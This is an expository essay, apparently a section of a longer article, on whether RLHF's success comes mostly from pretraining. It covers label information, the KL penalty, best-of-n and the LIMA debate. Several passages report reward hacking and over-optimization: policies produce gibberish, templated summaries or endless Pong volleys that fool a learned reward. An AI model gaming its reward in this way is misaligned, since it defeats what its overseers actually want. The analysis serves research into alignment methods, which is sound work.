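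Pretraining probably did save labels on judging text. Ziegler and colleagues needed about as many human choices to teach a model to recognize vivid English as Christiano and colleagues needed for a single Atari game. The Atari reward network had to learn from scratch to recognize the ball and the paddle, whereas the reward model for style started with GPT-2's knowledge of English. Ibarz and colleagues tried starting part of their Atari reward model from a network trained on CIFAR, a set of small photographs, which helped slightly on a few games. Photographs look very little like Atari screens, so this result is weak evidence of how much a better-matched start would help.

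Finally, a label count shows how many labels a project collected, which may be more than it needed. Christiano and colleagues tried to use as few queries as possible. OpenAI's 2020 team collected comparisons in batches over the life of the project, retrained on all its data each time, and thought that a simpler and more systematic approach could probably get the same results. It also found that each doubling of the number of comparisons, between 8,000 and 64,000, raised the reward model's accuracy at predicting human choices by about 1.1 percent, so eight times as many labels raised it by a little over 3 percent. Developers with a product to sell may well pay for that improvement, and their larger budgets explain some of the growth in the table.

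### How much a choice can tell a model

The number of labels also limits how much the model could have learned from people's choices. Suppose everything else about training is fixed in advance, including the pretrained model, the prompts, the algorithm and its random numbers. If people make n choices between two options, there are 2ⁿ possible sequences of choices, so training can produce at most 2ⁿ different models, and picking one of them takes at most n bits. This holds even when later questions depend on earlier answers, because each answer still only doubles the number of possible sequences.

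The 64,832 comparisons of 2020 carried at most one bit each, or about 8 kilobytes in total, roughly the size of 1,300 words of plain text. The 6.7-billion-parameter model that OpenAI trained with them takes up about 13 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. A choice among four options carries at most 2 bits, so the 5,000 choices used to train GPT-2 in a style carried at most 10,000 bits, or 1.25 kilobytes. The 33,000 rankings for InstructGPT could carry more, because four answers can be ranked in 24 ways and nine answers in 362,880. Each ranking could carry at most 4.6 to 18.5 bits, depending on the number of answers, for a maximum of 19 to 76 kilobytes in total.

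The bound needs a small adjustment for ties. In 2017 people could also mark two clips as equally good, and a choice among three answers can carry up to 1.58 bits. In 2020 labelers recorded their confidence on a nine-point scale, but the reward model trained only on which summary they preferred.

The labels carried much less information than this ceiling. At 0.35 bits per comparison, the 2020 labels held about 22,000 bits, or less than 3 kilobytes. A choice also carries a full bit only if both outcomes were equally likely beforehand. When one summary is obviously better, the reward model can usually predict the choice and learns almost nothing from it. Christiano and colleagues tried to get more from each label by asking about pairs on which several reward networks disagreed, but on some tasks this did worse than choosing pairs at random. Ibarz and colleagues found no gain from this method.

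Eight kilobytes can't hold the vocabulary of English, let alone the facts a chat model knows, so the people comparing summaries did not teach the model either of those things. They could, however, show which kind of summary they wanted, out of the many the model could write.

Even with this limit, the model could have learned new skills while training on the labels. The simulated robot learned to backflip from 900 comparisons, which carried at most 1,426 bits (about 180 bytes) even counting ties. The simulator supplied the rest of what the robot needed.

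A language model has no such simulator during RLHF. It receives only prompts, its own answers and the reward model's scores, so it can't learn new facts about the world at this stage except those the prompts or scores convey. It can still become better at using the information it already has. A chess program that starts with only the rules, which fit on a page, can become very strong by playing against itself, because self-play does the large amount of computation needed to work out what the rules imply. Counting bits can't settle whether RLHF does something similar with language.

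A demonstration can carry more information than a comparison because the person can write any answer. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so each token can carry up to 15.6 bits. An answer of 100 tokens could carry up to about 1,560 bits, as much as 1,560 comparisons. If the 13,000 demonstrations for InstructGPT averaged 100 tokens, they could carry up to about 2.5 megabytes, at least 30 times the maximum for the rankings.

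Most of that information is not new to the model, because a pretrained model can predict much of a sensible answer from the words before it. Only the part it fails to predict is new. If that part came to 2 bits per token, the 13,000 answers would carry about 325 kilobytes, still more than four times the most the rankings could hold. A demonstration can also state a fact that was not in the model's training data, whereas a comparison can teach a fact only if the model happens to produce it in one of the answers and the labeler knows it is right.

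The usefulness of feedback doesn't grow in proportion to the number of bits it contains. Ibarz and colleagues say that comparisons convey only a few hundred bits per hour of human time. Their agents could take 18 actions at each step, so each step of a recorded demonstration carries up to 4.2 bits. The demonstrations for Private Eye, about 12 minutes of play, come to at most 45,000 bits, while a person could make about 150 comparisons in that time. Yet demonstrations typically only halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play, far less than the 300-fold saving the bit counts might suggest. Much of what a recording contains is irrelevant to the goal, such as the exact frame on which the expert moved the joystick.

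Demonstrations can also teach the agent the expert's bad habits. On Enduro, where the expert played relatively poorly, adding demonstrations made the agent worse. A comparison contains far less information than a demonstration, but it directly evaluates something the agent has just done.

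## The KL penalty that holds the policy near its starting model

The simulated robots of 2017 had no skills to lose when training began, but a pretrained language model can already write, and training it against a reward can destroy that ability. The KL penalty guards against this by keeping the policy near a fixed earlier model, called the reference model. The need for this penalty looks like good evidence that pretraining accounts for most of RLHF's success, since it suggests that a learned reward is useful only while the policy stays close to what the model could already do.

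### The penalized reward

Let r(x, y) be the score that the reward model gives to answer y for prompt x. Let ρ(y|x) be the probability that the reference model would give that answer, and π(y|x) the probability that the policy would. Instead of maximizing r, the reinforcement learning algorithm maximizes

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. When the policy and the reference model give an answer the same probability, the logarithm is zero and the answer keeps its full score. If the policy has become 60 times as likely to give the answer, the natural logarithm is about 4.1, and with β at 0.2 the answer loses about 0.82 points. An answer that has become less likely gains points.

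The average of that logarithm over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

KL(π, ρ) = average, over answers y drawn from π, of log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

The KL divergence between the policy and its starting model is zero when both give every answer the same probability, and positive otherwise. Its unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

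*Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) introduced the penalty to improve a network that had learned to predict the next note of a melody. The network's tunes wandered without a theme. Rules of music theory could serve as a reward, but they don't capture everything that makes a tune pleasing. Earlier researchers had pretrained their networks only to give reinforcement learning a starting point, and reinforcement learning then overwrote what the networks had learned. Jaques and colleagues kept a frozen copy of the pretrained network and penalized the new one for diverging from it. In their account, the network learns most of its information from data, and the rewards correct certain properties of its output. Listeners rated the resulting melodies as more pleasing than the pretrained network's.

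In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues extended the penalty to fine-tuning GPT-2 with human comparisons, and gave three reasons for it. It encourages variety in the policy's answers, and it keeps the policy within the range of text where the reward model's scores are valid. In the style tasks it was also part of the goal, because labelers judged only how happy or descriptive a continuation was, and the team relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* repeats the first two reasons but not the third, perhaps because its labelers judged the quality of the whole summary.

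The reference model changed between these two projects. In 2019 it was the pretrained GPT-2, which for the style tasks had also been trained to predict the next token in a collection of books. In 2020, and later for InstructGPT, it was the SFT model. From then on, the KL divergence measured how far reinforcement learning had moved the policy from the SFT model, not its distance from the base model.

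Developers can fix β, or they can set a target KL divergence and adjust β to reach it. For summaries, Ziegler and colleagues fixed β at 0.1 on news articles and 0.03 on Reddit posts, and the 2020 team used 0.05. But training runs with the same β sometimes ended with quite different KL divergences from the reference model, which made them hard to compare. For the style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues therefore set a target of 10 nats for positive sentiment and 6 for descriptiveness. They adjusted β by up to 2 percent at a time, raising it when the divergence was above the target and lowering it when it was below.

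### The best policy under a penalty

It is possible to work out exactly which policy maximizes the penalized reward. Take a single prompt, so that x can drop out of the notation, and define a new distribution over answers:

π\*(y) = ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

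r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/ρ(y)) + β log Z

Putting this into the formula for R makes ρ cancel, which leaves

R(y) = β log Z − β log(π(y)/π\*(y))

Multiplying the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the weight of the KL penalty, then dividing by a constant Z so the probabilities sum to 1, gives a policy π\*. For any policy π, the average reward minus the KL penalty equals β log Z − β KL(π, π\*). The policy doesn't affect the first term. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best policy.

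Suppose that when a user asks for the moon landing to be explained to a child, the reference model tells a simple story about the astronauts only 1 percent of the time. The reward model scores that answer 1 point above every other answer, which are all equal, and β is 0.2. The odds of the story are then multiplied by exp(1/0.2), or about 148. They rise from 1 to 99 against to about 3 to 2 in favor, so the policy tells the story about 60 percent of the time. The KL divergence is

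0.6 × log(0.6/0.01) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.99) ≈ 2.1 nats

The policy stops there because every answer now has the same penalized reward. The story earns 1 point and loses 0.82 to the penalty, leaving 0.18. The other answers earn nothing, but they get a bonus of 0.18 for having become less likely than they were.

An answer that the reference model gives once in a billion tries also has its odds multiplied by 148, but it would still appear only about once in 7 million tries. With these settings, a learned reward can make an uncommon answer common, but not one that the reference model practically never gives.

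Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule, which describes how to revise a belief given evidence. The reference model is the prior, the belief held before the evidence. The reward supplies the evidence, with exp(r/β) as the likelihood, and the best policy is the posterior. A smaller β gives the evidence more weight. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof of the equivalence and notes that it was already known in work on control as inference, which treats choosing actions as a probability problem.

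The Bayesian reading explains why the penalty belongs in the objective. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, or on several if they tie. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and stress that it would happen even with a perfect reward model. They concede that one might want only the best output for a translation or summary, but argue that the full distribution is still useful because it lets developers measure the model's uncertainty.

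The reading also separates two ways training can go wrong. The target distribution may not describe what people want, or training may not reach it. Ziegler and colleagues saw the second problem in a test where they knew the reward function and could estimate the best possible policy by reweighting samples from the reference model. After 2 million continuations, their trained policy still earned much less reward than the best possible one, though further training closed most of the gap.

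### The same trade-off without training

Best-of-n uses a reward model without changing the language model. The developer draws n answers from the reference model and keeps the one that scores highest. This is wasteful, since the other n − 1 answers go in the bin, but it moves the distribution of answers in much the same way as reinforcement learning does. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* gives the distance:

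KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

We can rank all the answers the reference model might give from lowest to highest score and assign each a position u between 0 and 1, so that a single draw is equally likely to land anywhere in that range. For the best of n draws to land at u, the other n − 1 draws must all fall below u, so best-of-n multiplies the probability of the answer at u by n × u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over the answers best-of-n selects. The average of log u over those answers is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

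For n = 16 the formula gives 1.84 nats. The 2020 team used n up to 2,048, which gives 6.6 nats. Best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely as it was under the starting model. In the moon example, 16 draws include the astronaut story only about 15 percent of the time, and matching the penalized policy's 60 percent takes 91 draws.

Best-of-n also comes close to the highest average score possible at a given KL from the reference model. If the scores of the reference model's answers follow a bell curve, the formula for π\* implies that the average score rises by √(2 × KL) standard deviations. At 1.84 nats, that is a rise of 1.92 standard deviations, compared with 1.77 for best-of-16.

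The square root also fits the finding by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic that average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence throughout training. Korbak and colleagues list this among the regularities that the Bayesian view does not yet explain. The bell-curve calculation at least gives the right shape, although a policy partway through training may not have gained the most reward possible for its KL divergence.

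Reinforcement learning evidently moves the policy farther from its starting model than a given reward requires. "Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" (2020) compared best-of-n with policies that PPO had trained to the same average reward. Labelers judged the summaries to be of similar quality, but the PPO policies had moved farther from the SFT model. Some of that movement did not raise the reward, so the KL divergence overstates how much useful selection reinforcement learning has done.

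### When the penalty is weak or missing

Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 with no KL penalty, using their classifier of Amazon reviews to reward positive text. The policy gave the same continuation to a prompt about a woman in love and to one about whether a man had been on an aircraft that exploded: "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier rated such text 99.97 percent likely to be positive.

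They then replaced the penalty with a bonus for variety. The continuations varied a little more but were still gibberish, with the same average score. The KL divergence has two parts, one that rises as the policy's answers become less varied and one that rises as they become less probable under the reference model. The variety bonus replaces only the first, so the second must be what had kept GPT-2 writing English.

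In this experiment the goal was defined as the classifier's score, so the policy had done what it was trained to do. The classifier had learned to distinguish happy reviews from unhappy ones, but its training didn't teach it that a string of adverbs isn't a sentence. The reference model had learned this, and the KL penalty made that knowledge part of the policy's training objective.

*Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020) studied weaker penalties by training several policies with different values of β against an early version of its reward model. Labelers compared the resulting summaries with those the Reddit posters had written. The summaries improved with light optimization, but with more, labelers' preferences fell behind what the reward model predicted. Eventually the scores became anti-correlated with human preferences, so higher-scoring summaries tended to be worse.

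The most extreme policy had a KL divergence of 250 nats from the SFT model, or more than 5 nats per token, since its summaries were at most 48 tokens long. Its summary of a post by a man who wanted to take up gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby", complained about negative effects on his progress, and ended with a rude demand for a change of policy. Its summaries of posts about a broken fridge and an unhelpful roommate followed almost the same template, though they were still recognizably about the posts, unlike GPT-2's adverbs.

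Over-optimization also happens with rewards that aren't learned. "Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" (2020) used best-of-n to optimize ROUGE, a formula that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary, and quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than it did with the reward models.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured the decline more precisely. Measuring it with people would have taken a huge number of labels, because the effects are small and the curve needs many points. The researchers instead let a fixed "gold-standard" reward model play the part of the human labelers. They trained other reward models, the proxies, on its choices, optimized policies against the proxies, and checked the results with the gold model. Over-optimization appeared with both reinforcement learning and best-of-n. For reinforcement learning, the gold score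 followed the curve

gold score = d × (a − b log d), where d = √KL

The constants a and b depend on the size of the proxy and the number of comparisons it was trained on. The gold score starts at zero, rises to a peak and then falls. The formula implies that the policy has lost its entire gain once its KL divergence reaches about 7.4 times the value at the peak, whatever a and b are.

It is still unclear how much farther a policy can safely move from its starting model when its reward model has more human labels. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 study varied the number of comparisons but did not find an explicit law for their effect.

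Methods such as DPO, which train on comparisons without a separate reward model, don't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same curve to policies trained with these methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold reward. The curve fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, though a quadratic in d did about as well. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

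Training can stay out of the declining part of the curve without the penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an analysis of the risks of systems built on predictive models, reports that an explicit KL penalty often changes little compared with stopping training once the policy has moved a set distance. In the experiments it cites, the penalty produced more proxy reward at the same distance but no more true reward. PPO also limits the size of each step, which restrains the policy somewhat even without the penalty. Quality seems to depend mainly on how far the policy has moved, and the penalty is one convenient way to control that distance.

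### Labels at the start or throughout

The 2017 system had no KL penalty, since its reference model would have been a network that moved at random. Christiano and colleagues instead protected the reward model by collecting comparisons throughout training. To test whether this mattered, they used simulated labelers to train other agents on comparisons collected only at the start.

These agents did badly. The reward network had learned only from early, clumsy behavior and captured only part of the true goal. On Pong, this sometimes taught the agent to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of shots. Christiano and colleagues concluded that, in general, people need to give feedback while the agent is learning.

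OpenAI's 2020 summarization work seemed to contradict this, since the team got good results while keeping the reward model fixed during each training run. In an online discussion of the study, one reader asked how to reconcile it with the Pong result, and another suggested that the KL term missing from the Pong setup was enough to explain the difference. Without that penalty, the Pong agent could move to behavior the labels had never covered, where the reward network's scores were unreliable.

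This is plausible but incomplete. The summaries from the 250-nat policy are fairly similar to the Pong volleys, since in both cases the policy repeats whatever a fixed reward model happens to overrate. But adding the penalty in 2017 would not have solved the problem, because holding the agent close to a policy that moved its paddle at random would have prevented it from learning Pong. The penalty is useful only when the starting model is already fairly good, and pretraining made the summarization model good enough.

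The 2019 experiments also show that a penalty doesn't always make up for old labels. For the style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues found no real difference between collecting 5,000 labels at the start and collecting them during training, with labelers splitting 50 to 50 on sentiment and 48 to 52 on descriptiveness. For summaries, labelers preferred the policy that had received labels throughout training in 64 percent of comparisons on Reddit posts (the paper's introduction gives 71 percent) and 65 percent on news. The policy with early labels often wrote inaccurate summaries. Each figure comes from a single pair of training runs, and the team warned that part of the advantage on an automatic measure could be noise.

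Collecting labels during training was also difficult. A bug anywhere in the system broke the whole run, and by the time the labeling company detected a careless worker, some of that person's choices had already gone into the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues recommended collecting labels in batches as a compromise, and the 2020 team did so. Its later batches included comparisons of summaries from policies it had already trained, so its success isn't clear evidence that labels gathered only at the start are enough.

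A reward model is reliable only on text similar to what its labelers compared. Training it on new labels widens that range, and the KL penalty keeps the policy's outputs within it.

### Does the penalty show that pretraining did the work?

The argument from the penalty to the credit for pretraining has several steps:

1. Without the penalty, reward training turns a language model's answers into gibberish or repetition.
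2. With it, the best policy is the reference model with its answers reweighted, so the policy can give only answers that the reference model could have given.
3. The policies that people like have moved only a few nats from the reference model.
4. A policy that has moved so little still behaves mostly like the reference model.
5. The reference model got its abilities from pretraining.

If all of this is right, pretraining did most of the work and the reward model made a small correction.

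Korbak and colleagues make a similar-sounding claim, that RLHF succeeds because of KL minimization rather than reward maximization. They point out that reinforcement learning degenerates without the KL term, while generative distributional control, which minimizes a different KL divergence and isn't reinforcement learning, gets comparable results. But that method's target distribution is also built from both the reference model and the reward. The evidence bears on which algorithm to use to reach the target, but it doesn't show that the reward contributed little to the target.

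The gibberish that appears without the penalty comes partly from errors in the reward model. A reward model that scored every possible string as a careful reader would could never rank "These These These" above a sentence. Training against it without a penalty might still produce a single answer to each prompt, but that answer would be good. The 2017 agents also learned without a reference model as long as new labels kept arriving. The need for the penalty therefore shows that a reward model trained on a limited set of comparisons doesn't capture what ordinary language looks like outside them, and that pretraining does. This is a contribution from pretraining, but it doesn't measure how much the reward model contributed where its scores were good.

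In theory, the KL penalty at the strength actually used rules out very little. The policy only reweights the reference model's answers, but the reweighting can be enormous. With β at 0.05, the value the 2020 team used, a reward lead of 1 point multiplies an answer's odds by exp(20), or about 485 million. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, a 1-point lead means only that 73 percent of labelers would choose that answer. With that lead, an answer that the reference model gives once in a billion tries would reach about 33 percent.

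In practice, the policy is also limited by which answers it samples. The 2020 policy wrote about a million summaries during training, so it would almost certainly never have produced a one-in-a-billion answer if its probabilities had stayed fixed. But they change during training. Suppose a good answer requires five independent choices, each of which the reference model makes 1 percent of the time. The reference model makes all five together once in 10 billion tries, so sampling from it would almost certainly not turn up the complete answer. If the reward model gives 1 point for each good choice and β is 0.2, the policy can learn the choices separately, and the probability of each rises to 60 percent. The complete answer then appears about 8 percent of the time, with a total KL divergence of about 10.5 nats.

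One way to judge the size of a KL divergence of a few nats is to ask how large n would have to be for best-of-n sampling to move as far from the starting model.

| Policy | KL in nats | n for the same distance |
|---|---|---|
| Moon example, β = 0.2 | 2.1 | about 21 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, descriptive text | 6 | about 1,100 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, positive text | 10 | about 60,000 |
| Over-optimized summaries, 2020 | 250 | about 10^109 |

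The two 2019 policies wrote only 24 tokens at a time. Measured by KL divergence, the policy trained for positive text was as far from GPT-2 as if someone had sampled 60,000 continuations for every prompt and kept the most positive one. PPO is less efficient than best-of-n, so the policy's actual gain was smaller than this comparison implies. Still, without a reward model, someone would have had to read a large number of GPT-2's continuations to choose the best ones, and that selection is work even if GPT-2 wrote every continuation.

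Even a small KL divergence can accompany a large change in behavior. If a model swears in 5 percent of its answers and training stops this without changing anything else, its KL divergence from the starting model is only 0.05 nats. Averaging over prompts can hide even larger changes. Suppose a model refuses 1 percent of dangerous requests before training and 99 percent afterwards. The KL divergence on those requests is about 4.5 nats. If only one request in 100 is dangerous and the model answers the rest as before, the average is 0.045 nats, though a developer deciding whether to release the model would probably care more about this change than any other.

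In 2019, the reference model's contribution could be credited to pretraining, but since 2020 the usual reference has been an SFT model. If an InstructGPT policy stays close to its reference model, pretraining and the contractors' written answers share the credit, and the KL divergence doesn't measure how much each contributed.

A mistake at OpenAI in 2019 came close to being an experiment that isolates the effect of the reward. A code change reversed the sign of the reward, so the policy learned to write what labelers liked least. This would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, which kept the model close to natural English. Labelers had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, and the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the prompt. Elsewhere, the same pretrained model learned to write cheerful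 stories. The penalty kept it fluent in both cases, so the difference in what it wrote came from the reward.

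## The superficial alignment hypothesis and the 1,000-example test

The KL penalty keeps an InstructGPT-style policy near its SFT model, so how much credit pretraining deserves depends heavily on what it takes to make a good SFT model. In 2023 a team of mostly Meta researchers trained an assistant on only 1,000 examples, without a reward model. They concluded that pretraining matters far more than later training stages.

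### The hypothesis and its corollary

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis (SAH), which holds that a model gains its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely" in pretraining. Alignment, meaning all the training that turns a base model into an assistant, then teaches the model which of its many learned formats to use with people. In the moon example, GPT-3 had presumably read enough to explain the landing, and further training taught it to do so when asked.

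"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" derives a testable corollary from the hypothesis. If alignment mostly teaches style, "a rather small set of examples" should be enough to tune a pretrained model. Success with a few examples would not prove the hypothesis, though, because a model tuned on them might also do well on a test that mainly rewards style, whatever the source of its abilities.

Zhou and colleagues do not say how good a model must be to count as sufficiently tuned. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) argues that "knowledge" and "capabilities" also lack precise definitions, and offers a formal version of the hypothesis.

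### How the 1,000 examples were chosen

LIMA, short for "Less Is More for Alignment", started from the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's base model LLaMA and was trained on examples from several sources.

| Source | Examples | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums | 400 | High-scoring questions, each with its top answer if that answer had a score of at least 10 |
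| wikiHow, a site of how-to articles | 200 | Articles sampled across 19 categories |
| Reddit's forum for fiction prompts | 150 | Picked by hand from the most upvoted posts |
| Super-Natural Instructions, a collection of language tasks | 50 | One random example from each of 50 tasks |
| The researchers themselves | 200 | Prompts and answers written for the project |

Zhou and colleagues wanted varied prompts and answers in a uniform style. They dropped Stack Exchange answers that were very short or very long, used the first person, or referred to other answers. The answers they wrote themselves often acknowledged the question before answering it. Thirteen of their prompts were toxic or malicious, and for these they wrote partial or full refusals.

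The 1,000 examples were long, with answers totaling about 685,000 tokens. If 2 bits of each token were new to the model, as assumed earlier for InstructGPT's demonstrations, the answers carried about 170 kilobytes of new information. InstructGPT's 33,000 rankings could have carried at most 76 kilobytes, so the smaller dataset probably gave its model more information.

Zhou and colleagues then ran ordinary SFT. LIMA got worse at predicting held-out Stack Exchange answers as its own answers improved, so they couldn't use prediction accuracy to decide when to stop training. Instead they chose among saved versions of the model by hand, using 50 held-out prompts. LIMA therefore involved a little human selection, though it had no reward model.

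### What people preferred

The test had 300 prompts, 230 written by a second group of researchers on the team and 70 taken from Reddit. For each prompt, crowd workers saw one answer from LIMA and one from another model, and marked which was better or that neither was significantly better. The other models included GPT-4 and DaVinci003, an earlier OpenAI model, both trained with RLHF, and Anthropic's Claude, trained with feedback from an AI model.

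| Rival | LIMA equal or better | Rival better |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 43% | 57% |
| Claude | 46% | 54% |
| Google's Bard | 58% | 42% |
| DaVinci003 | 65% | 35% |

LIMA also usually beat Alpaca 65B, which was the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 answers that an OpenAI model had generated.

"Equal or better" overstates LIMA's performance because it counts every tie in LIMA's favor. Against Claude, LIMA won 24 percent of comparisons and tied 22 percent, so Claude was equal or better in 76 percent. Two equally good models that tied this often would each win 39 percent and be equal or better in 61 percent. By that standard, LIMA's 43 percent against GPT-4 is a clear loss. Yet The Decoder's *Meta's new LIMA language model reaches GPT-4 level* reported that LIMA had caught up, and *The RL/LLM Taxonomy Tree* (2024), a survey, reports that its answers outperformed GPT-4's.

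LIMA's result against DaVinci003 bears most directly on RLHF, but the margin is narrow. If ties were as common as they were against Claude, LIMA won about 43 percent of the comparisons and lost 35 percent. With 300 prompts, the standard error on that 8-point difference is about 5 points, so chance could explain it.

### Does LIMA show that the reward model added little?

Zhou and colleagues took their results as strong evidence for the power of pretraining relative to large-scale instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. But none of their comparisons changes the reward while holding the base model fixed. LIMA and DaVinci003 had different base models, so LIMA may have done well because LLaMA was better pretrained, because LIMA's examples were better, or because RLHF had added little to DaVinci003. The wins for GPT-4 and Claude don't show that their feedback training helped, since they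 may also have had better base models. Only Alpaca shared LIMA's base model, and it had no reward model either.

LIMA is better evidence on the narrower question of whether a developer with a strong base model needs a reward model to build a reasonable assistant. The team graded 50 of the model's answers by hand, calling 25 excellent and finding that 6 failed to do what the prompt asked, which was a respectable result for a chatbot in spring 2023.

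Critics objected that Zhou and colleagues ran no standard benchmarks, which are much cheaper than human evaluation and would have shown whether LIMA's answers were correct. Defenders replied that benchmarks have problems too, including wrong answer keys and questions that leak into pretraining data. They added that GPT-4 was the best model available, so winning even some comparisons against it was an achievement. Both points are fair, but neither helps test the hypothesis, because it is about knowledge and capabilities, and crowd workers' preferences are a weak measure of either.

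Another objection is that developers use RLHF largely to make models consistent and safe, which a test of one answer per prompt measures poorly. A model that gives slightly better answers nine times in ten and a dangerous one the tenth time would win most such comparisons. Zhou and colleagues concede that LIMA is less robust than commercial models, and that an unlucky sample or an adversarial prompt often produces a weak response. LIMA responded safely to 80 percent of 30 sensitive prompts, including 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. When one user wanted to drug a neighbor's barking dog without anyone noticing, LIMA suggested an antihistamine and began to explain the dose. The rival models didn't take this test, so it can't show how much their feedback training helped.

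The hypothesis is only that a small set of examples is sufficient, not that the resulting model will be safe. This makes the corollary hard to refute, because the result depends on what counts as sufficient. LIMA passes if an 80 percent safety rate is enough, but a company with millions of users would not accept that rate and might pay for a reward model to improve it.

Some critics expect any small set of good examples to leave this gap. A base model has learned to imitate many kinds of writers, including dishonest and hostile ones. A thousand helpful answers make the helpful writers more likely, but a writer who misbehaves only in some other situation would have produced the same answers. Comparisons between answers can directly lower the probability of bad ones, but only when the model produces them and a labeler sees them, so reward modeling narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

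### Quality, diversity and quantity

Zhou and colleagues also used a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA to test what makes a small dataset work. The smaller model was unstable with 1,000 examples, so they trained it on at least 2,000. ChatGPT graded its answers for helpfulness on a scale of 1 to 6.

Training on filtered Stack Exchange answers beat training on unfiltered ones by 0.5 points. Stack Exchange also beat wikiHow, whose answers were good but whose prompts were all "how to" questions, though the two sources differ in other ways. Using up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples brought no improvement. In conversation, adding only 30 dialogues to the original 1,000 examples cut LIMA's failures from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46.

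These results support the corollary, but the finding about quality is also some evidence for the value of human feedback. The Stack Exchange filter relied partly on answers' scores, which come from readers' votes. Choosing the top answer to a question is a form of best-of-n, with forum members' votes in place of a reward model. The length and style filters also contributed to the 0.5 points, and the experiment does not separate their effect from that of the votes.

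Careful selection may matter less than it seemed. *A Simple but Tough-to-Beat Baseline for Instruction Fine-Tuning* fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the 1,000 examples with the longest answers in the Alpaca dataset. With GPT-4 as the judge, its model beat one trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples in 46.3 percent of comparisons and lost in 28.3 percent. Either long answers are unusually good training material, or GPT-4's judgments favor long answers. The second possibility would also weaken the evidence for LIMA, which also rests on judgments of which answer looks better.

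### Copying a stronger model's style

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested that weakness directly in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, published the same month as LIMA. They fine-tuned base models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT answers, most of which users had posted online, and varied the amount of training data from 300,000 to 150 million tokens. Crowd workers compared the resulting models with ChatGPT on 255 prompts and rated about 70 percent of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's, a higher share than LIMA achieved against any of the four rivals in the table.

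On benchmarks of general knowledge, factual questions and coding, the models trained to imitate ChatGPT did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions from Google searches, the 13-billion-parameter base model scored 20, the imitation model built from it scored 15, and ChatGPT scored 31. Scores rose steadily with the size of the base model but not with the amount of imitation data.

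The copies had learned ChatGPT's writing style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the LLaMA base model also did so 13 percent of the time, and a copy trained on 150 million tokens did so 81 percent of the time. ChatGPT used a list again 83 percent of the time when asked the same question twice. Training also raised the share of answers in an authoritative tone from 57 to 98 percent. Crowd workers who lacked the expertise or time to check the answers often took this style as a sign of accuracy.

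This undermines LIMA's main evidence but supports its hypothesis. Gudibande and colleagues agree that pretraining is the main source of a model's capabilities and that fine-tuning mostly teaches the model to extract what it knows. A narrow dataset of 6,000 questions and answers, generated in the style of Natural Questions, did better, raising the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 20 to 27. The gain may come partly from learning to give short answers and partly from new facts, but the experiment does not distinguish them.

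The study did not try reinforcement learning on the copies, though it mentions that this might improve the results, so it compares only pretraining and imitation.

### Where more examples keep helping

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested the corollary on tasks with right answers. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on growing sets of up to 10,000 examples. The tasks included grade-school math word problems (GSM8K) and multi-step questions, where a model must find one fact to look up another.

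Accuracy followed a power law. If D is the number of examples and b is a constant that depends on the model and task, then

accuracy ∝ D^(1/b)

If b were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.6. The curve never plateaus, but accuracy can't exceed 100 percent, so the law can only hold over a limited range. There were 7,500 examples for math and 2,700 for multi-step questions.

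GPT-4o then sorted the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors dropped with the first 100 examples and changed little after that, while reasoning errors kept falling as the dataset grew. These results are consistent with LIMA's plateau, because ChatGPT's grades for general helpfulness could level off while math accuracy was still rising.

A second experiment compared two versions of Llama 3 8B, one trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples and the other on 1,000 examples of the task itself.

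| | LIMA's examples | Task examples |
|---|---|---|
| Math: correct answers | 14.7% | 46.5% |
| Math: GPT-4o preferred its answer | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Multi-step questions: correct answers | 21% | 36% |
| Multi-step questions: GPT-4o preferred its answer | 20% | 57% |

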